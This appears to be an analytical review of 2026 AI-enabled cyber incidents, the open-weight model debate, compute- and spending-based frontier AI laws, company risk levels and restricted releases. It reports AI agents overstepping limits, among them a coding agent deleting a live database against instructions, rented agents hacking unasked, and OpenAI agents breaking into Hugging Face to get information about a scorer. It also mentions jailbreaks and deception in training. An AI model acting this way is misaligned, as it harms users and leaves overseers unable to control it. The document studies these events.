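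The defenders had planned to publish the repair on 22 October, but details leaked and PHP released it a day early. Richter (2026) reports in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* that Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Amazon could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaw. If it was through the leak, an attacker without a frontier model had benefited from someone else's model.

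Most of the visible disruption came from precautions. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely to install updates, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut its public database. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that evening. Few succeeded, because an attacker has to adapt the method to each target.

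The first confirmed break-ins began on 23 October. The security firm Dream found that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls and an internal server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that Dream believes the attackers were Chinese. They turned a published patch into successful attacks in two days. Dream saw signs of AI-assisted tools but, as Hacktron notes, had no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack.

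A small test suggests that the choice of model affects this kind of work. In Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a different system in a test environment. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. The open-weight GLM-5.3 made partial progress but had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open-weight models failed at the first step. This is weak evidence because it appears to be one attempt per model, by a company that works with such tools. GLM-5.3 had done better in Epoch AI's test, where it turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks.

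The Plex attacks needed much less. A fix had been available since early August, and attackers struck about a day after a detailed description of the flaw appeared, which does not seem to require a frontier model or a large organisation. Most of the victims were people who had not updated their home servers.

PHP has the same problem on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73 percent of installations were running versions that no longer received support. The foundation responsible for PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about two thirds in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

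### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued shortly before October that the danger of open-weight models was exaggerated. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the kind of danger. His evidence was that little seemed to have happened more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos, became public.

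Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stands by it but is "nervous about it", and notes that he is not a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability but not collapse. His main defence is that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

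The events of October don't refute Lambert, because defenders found the PHP flaws using closed models, and nobody has shown that an open-weight model caused the confirmed harm. But his original comparison has two weaknesses.

GLM-5.3 may not have been as good as Mythos. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Barry's lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

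The bigger problem is timing, because software makers with access to Mythos had several months to repair their programs before GLM-5.3 appeared. A quiet September is therefore evidence about a release after those repairs, and much weaker evidence about a release in April. Lambert's own earlier Interconnects piece, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, recognises the value of such a delay, calling it a "total blessing" that open models reproduce a capability 6 to 18 months after closed ones.

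The delay may already be too short to rely on. Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Uren agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that nobody could limit such abilities to well-meaning users any longer.

### Do accidents come first?

The dates of these incidents don't support the expectation that accidents and loss of control would appear first at the frontier, where the strongest models are. This objection doesn't apply to the related expectation that misuse would follow later, from many directions, as those models spread.

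| Date | Incident | Type | Who used the AI | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Coding agent deletes a live database | Accident | One customer | Rented |
| August 2025 (reported) | Theft and extortion at 17 or more organisations | Misuse | One criminal | Rented |
| September 2025 | Spying on about 30 organisations | Misuse | State-linked group | Rented |
| From April 2026 | Break-ins at three organisations | Accident | Anthropic | Its own |
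| July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Accident | OpenAI | Its own |
| October 2026 | 25 machines taken over through PHP | Misuse | Suspected Chinese group | Unknown, if any |

In the first row, an agent from the company Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin was an ordinary customer trying out the product. Both 2025 misuse cases also came well before the developers' own break-ins.

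Laboratory tests by Irregular, a security company, also found that agents it built from models anyone can rent sometimes hacked during routine work without being asked. Any company that gives such agents wide permissions could have the same accident.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. The developer has and tests each new ability before anyone else can use it, so an accident can happen before misuse is possible. The coordinated attack by hundreds of agents fits this pattern. It happened by accident inside OpenAI, which said that criminals may do the same in the future.

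The second half of the hypothesis, that misuse comes from many directions, also has some support. The known or suspected attackers include a lone criminal, state-linked groups and unidentified hackers. The Decoder mentions a study of terrorist groups that get around the restrictions on commercial chatbots to plan attacks. But much of this misuse came through rented models, so the people behind it didn't have to wait for open-weight ones.

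Scale made the clearest difference in the Hugging Face case, where the number of agents seems to have made new results possible. In the misuse cases, AI mostly let attackers carry out familiar attacks faster or against more victims.

### What case reports miss

The pattern in these cases may partly reflect who keeps records. Suppose frontier developers had 10 serious accidents and disclosed eight, while smaller companies had 100 and only two became public. Frontier developers would appear to have had four times as many accidents as smaller companies, when they actually had a tenth as many. Misuse of a downloaded model is even harder to count, because no provider sees it.

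Developers also influence what outsiders learn. OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate and had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report. The investigators spent six days at the company, could not run the main model themselves, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR says it considered how to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings. It also says the report indicates wherever OpenAI removed something important. After OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

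Attribution is uncertain in the misuse cases. Anthropic has published little of the evidence for its claim about the Chinese state. Palo Alto Networks' own researchers checked the tools and results of the firewall attacks, which is better evidence that the attacks happened than of who carried them out.

A lack of serious damage is also hard to interpret. Hacktron suggests that criminals may hold back because stolen code is difficult to sell and they risk prison. The Chinese group's purpose is unknown, and Dream believed the group still had access to the machines. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. The agents were looking for information about a scorer, which they could get without destroying anything. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not include whether they would have done more harm in other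 circumstances.

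## Where laws, companies and experts draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies have to act before the evidence from tests and incidents is complete, and they already treat some developers and models differently from the rest. Where they draw the line shows what informed people judge to be a difference in kind. That judgement may be wrong, and many of the people making it have money or votes at stake.

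According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a separate legal category for the most advanced systems is one of the few concrete ideas that industry and government mostly agree on. But they define the category differently.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act draws the line at 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that any model above the line has them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The European Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model above the line can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for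 general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

California's SB 53 sets the line ten times higher and adds a test of company size. The law imposes some duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and heavier ones on developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Illinois copied both tests in SB 315. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

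| Law | Line | What changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The provider notifies the EU's AI Office, tests the model, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The developer publishes basic facts about each new model and reports critical incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer also publishes and follows a safety framework, and regularly sends the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally |
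| Illinois SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar duties, plus the yearly audit |

The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue. Developers must also report a critical incident within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

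*Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act, published by the AI Act Service Desk, describes compute as an approximation of capability. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three practical advantages of using compute: it is strongly correlated with capability among models of the same type, it is fairly easy to measure and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that developers allocate compute before training starts, so a provider can know in advance that its model will cross the threshold.

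California's legislators gave a similar reason for sparing small firms. They wanted to follow the risks of the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But they also wrote that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law. They therefore drew the line based on where they think the danger is now. The law also leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activity, presumably because a state has little power to regulate it.

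The legal compute thresholds match capability only loosely. Epoch AI's rough estimates put GPT-5 above the European threshold but below the Californian one, Grok 4 above both, and Kimi K2.5 below both, although the three models have similar capability scores.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European and Californian rules call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. Two developers above the same threshold could assess their risks in very different ways and both claim to comply.

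### How a fixed threshold ages

Because of the access effect, a computing threshold that covers today's frontier models will soon exclude new models that are just as capable. Suppose a developer needs slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing to train a model. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance to a third each year, and that chips double in performance per dollar every two years. Three years later, another developer could train an equally good model with about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for about $1.3 million. That model would be below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

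A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would by then cost about $35 million, so companies well behind the new frontier would begin to exceed the threshold. It would exclude some models as capable as those it was meant to cover and include others that no longer stand out. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

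Both laws allow for this. The European Commission can change its threshold, and a Californian agency must review the state's definitions every year. But it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower the number. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve. That suits contests of relative strength. The same threshold can't also work for harms that need only a fixed level of capability, because for those it should fall as training becomes more efficient.

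As Ord's argument implied, heavier use of inference compute weakens training thresholds too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a paper on how regulation depends on scale, explains that regulators could once track leading developers by the chips and energy they bought, and roughly predict what a larger training run would produce. Both become harder when more of the improvement comes from methods other than larger training runs.

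### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest developers as whole companies. Their illustrative test covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.

Their best example against compute thresholds is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but OpenAI almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it. They also show how hard compute is to count. Legislators have to decide, for instance, whether to include failed training runs or the compute used by another model to generate training data. Developers would have reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

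A test based directly on dangerous capabilities would create a worse incentive than a spending threshold, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those capabilities. A company's spending is also harder to hide and changes more slowly than its models. Developers might split into several firms to stay under the threshold, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat such firms as one, and there are few companies to watch.

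Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company may guard an important algorithm badly, employ a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this argument, since the danger came partly from the number of agents and from OpenAI's faulty test, neither of which anyone could have seen from the model's training compute.

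The laws in California and Illinois combine the two approaches. A developer comes under the law because of its model, and many of the duties then apply to the company's conduct, including its internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixture as a sensible intermediate step. But because the heavier duties depend on revenue, a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and escape them. A test based on spending would cover it.

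Neither approach does much about a person who downloads an open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for a few large companies would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer beyond making infrastructure more resilient. They still expect the frontier to need its own rules. They write that some of its risks may be "distinctive in kind", such as a model that deceives its developers during training, and others "distinctive in degree", such as a greater risk of biological weapons. They also say that researchers dispute how well the experiments on deception predict real behaviour, so the evidence for their main example of a difference in kind is still uncertain.

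### The companies' own risk levels

AI companies are more specific than legislators about who might misuse a model. Anthropic distinguishes between help with non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. The non-novel level concerns individuals or small groups with basic technical training who might use AI to make weapons that experts already know how to make. The novel level concerns better-resourced teams, including experts, that might use AI to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

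The more serious level involves the more capable users. A state laboratory can already make known weapons, so help with those gives a new option only to people who lacked the skill, while help with a novel weapon could give one to experts as well. Whether an AI system creates a difference in kind therefore depends on whose options one counts.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not reached the novel-weapons level. Deciding that significant help falls short of that level takes a lot of judgement, and the company that made the decision also sells the model.

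OpenAI comes closest to using the distinction between degree and kind directly. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a "High" capability makes existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while a "Critical" one opens up ways that did not exist before. For cyberattacks the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the model can do | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target | Existing attackers who are short of time or skilled staff |
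| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction | Anyone with access, or the model itself if its developer loses control |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since OpenAI defines its cyber levels mainly by what the model can do. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

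OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and applied the level as a precaution. *Path to Astra*, published that September, named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. Smooth progress also crosses thresholds, so the seven months between the two announcements do not prove a sudden jump. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy network offers some independent support for a large change, but that was one small simulated network, far short of the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

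### Restricted releases

Both companies then limited who could use their models' hacking abilities. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of key partners. Its stated aim was "to secure the world's most critical software" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). This gave defenders a head start, which is how Toner recommends using the adaptation buffer.

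OpenAI instead restricted part of a model, Astra. It began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to include ChatGPT's paying customers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and OpenAI said it would widen that access through its Daybreak programme.

Withholding functions is a weaker barrier than withholding the model, because users may get around the safeguards with a jailbreak. Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any provider at present. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect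 and study them.

### Can a state still command a frontier company?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that day to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls.

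The government's letter gave no details of its concern. According to Gold, the order came after Amazon reported a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, but the government gave outsiders little to check it against.

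Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and four days later it withdrew the controls, ending the dispute. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

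These events support the view that a frontier company remains subject to its host state. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. The order does not seem to be a complete exception, either. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified.

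Segal gives reasons for the opposite view. He calls the leading laboratories geopolitical actors, partly because they understand their models better than any regulator does. He says they could set technical and safety standards that governments then find hard to change. He also quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it.

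The White House accord of September 2026 fits this second view better. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It asks the companies to supervise themselves, although the same government had earlier stopped two models in an afternoon. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

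A government may choose a voluntary accord because it wants its companies to grow quickly, so the accord doesn't prove that it had no alternative. Dahl saw power as a relation in a particular matter, so a government can have more power over a company in one matter than in another. The American government had almost complete power over Anthropic in deciding who could use Fable 5 in June, but it depended on companies for information about what the model could do. Its warning about one developer came from another large technology firm.

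Foreign customers were in the weakest position. A bank in Tokyo that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, and neither the bank nor the Japanese government had any say in the decision. It made little difference to them whether Anthropic is an independent actor or an instrument of the United States. Segal worries about a supplier being able to cut off a weaker country, and that was already the case for those two weeks.

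The June order is also weak evidence of what would happen if a company resisted, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company planning an AI-enabled coup would presumably hide its preparations, and it might have allies inside the government meant to stop it.

### What 272 experts expected

Companies' and governments' judgements are influenced by their interests, so it is useful to compare them with those of a wider group. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

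For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", began at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that both take practical, cost-effective measures.

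| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The top two categories overlap. "Cyberattacks and weapons" covers people who use AI as a tool, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or hacking that could do harm through misuse, accident or a system's own goals. The experts expected practical measures to reduce the risk from competition much more than the risk from centralised power. One expert attributed the risk from centralised power to "self-reinforcing dynamics" that favour the developers. Such dynamics are the third mark of a difference in kind, but the evidence for them here is one person's opinion.

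The experts gave governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for nearly all the risks. They thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable. They stressed developers mainly because early design decisions affect everything that people later do with a model. This agrees with the legislators' focus on a few companies. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal contribution to the harm. So we can't tell from a high rating whether the experts think the leading developers cause a different kind of risk or only have more means to prevent it.

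The probabilities deserve caution. The participants are specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and they rated severity only in fields where they claimed knowledge. In earlier research, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Europeans and North Americans made up 79 percent of the panel. The definition of catastrophe also treats a loss of just over $100 billion the same as a million deaths.

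An average can also hide disagreement, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over the worst outcomes. If four fifths of a panel said 5 percent and the rest said 87.5 percent, the average would be 21.5 percent, even though nobody on the panel gave that estimate.

The study's categories are an even bigger obstacle to comparing actors. "Cyberattacks and weapons" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a single person misusing an ordinary AI tool. Two experts could both answer 21 percent, one fearing governments and the other thousands of individuals, and the published figures would not show the difference.
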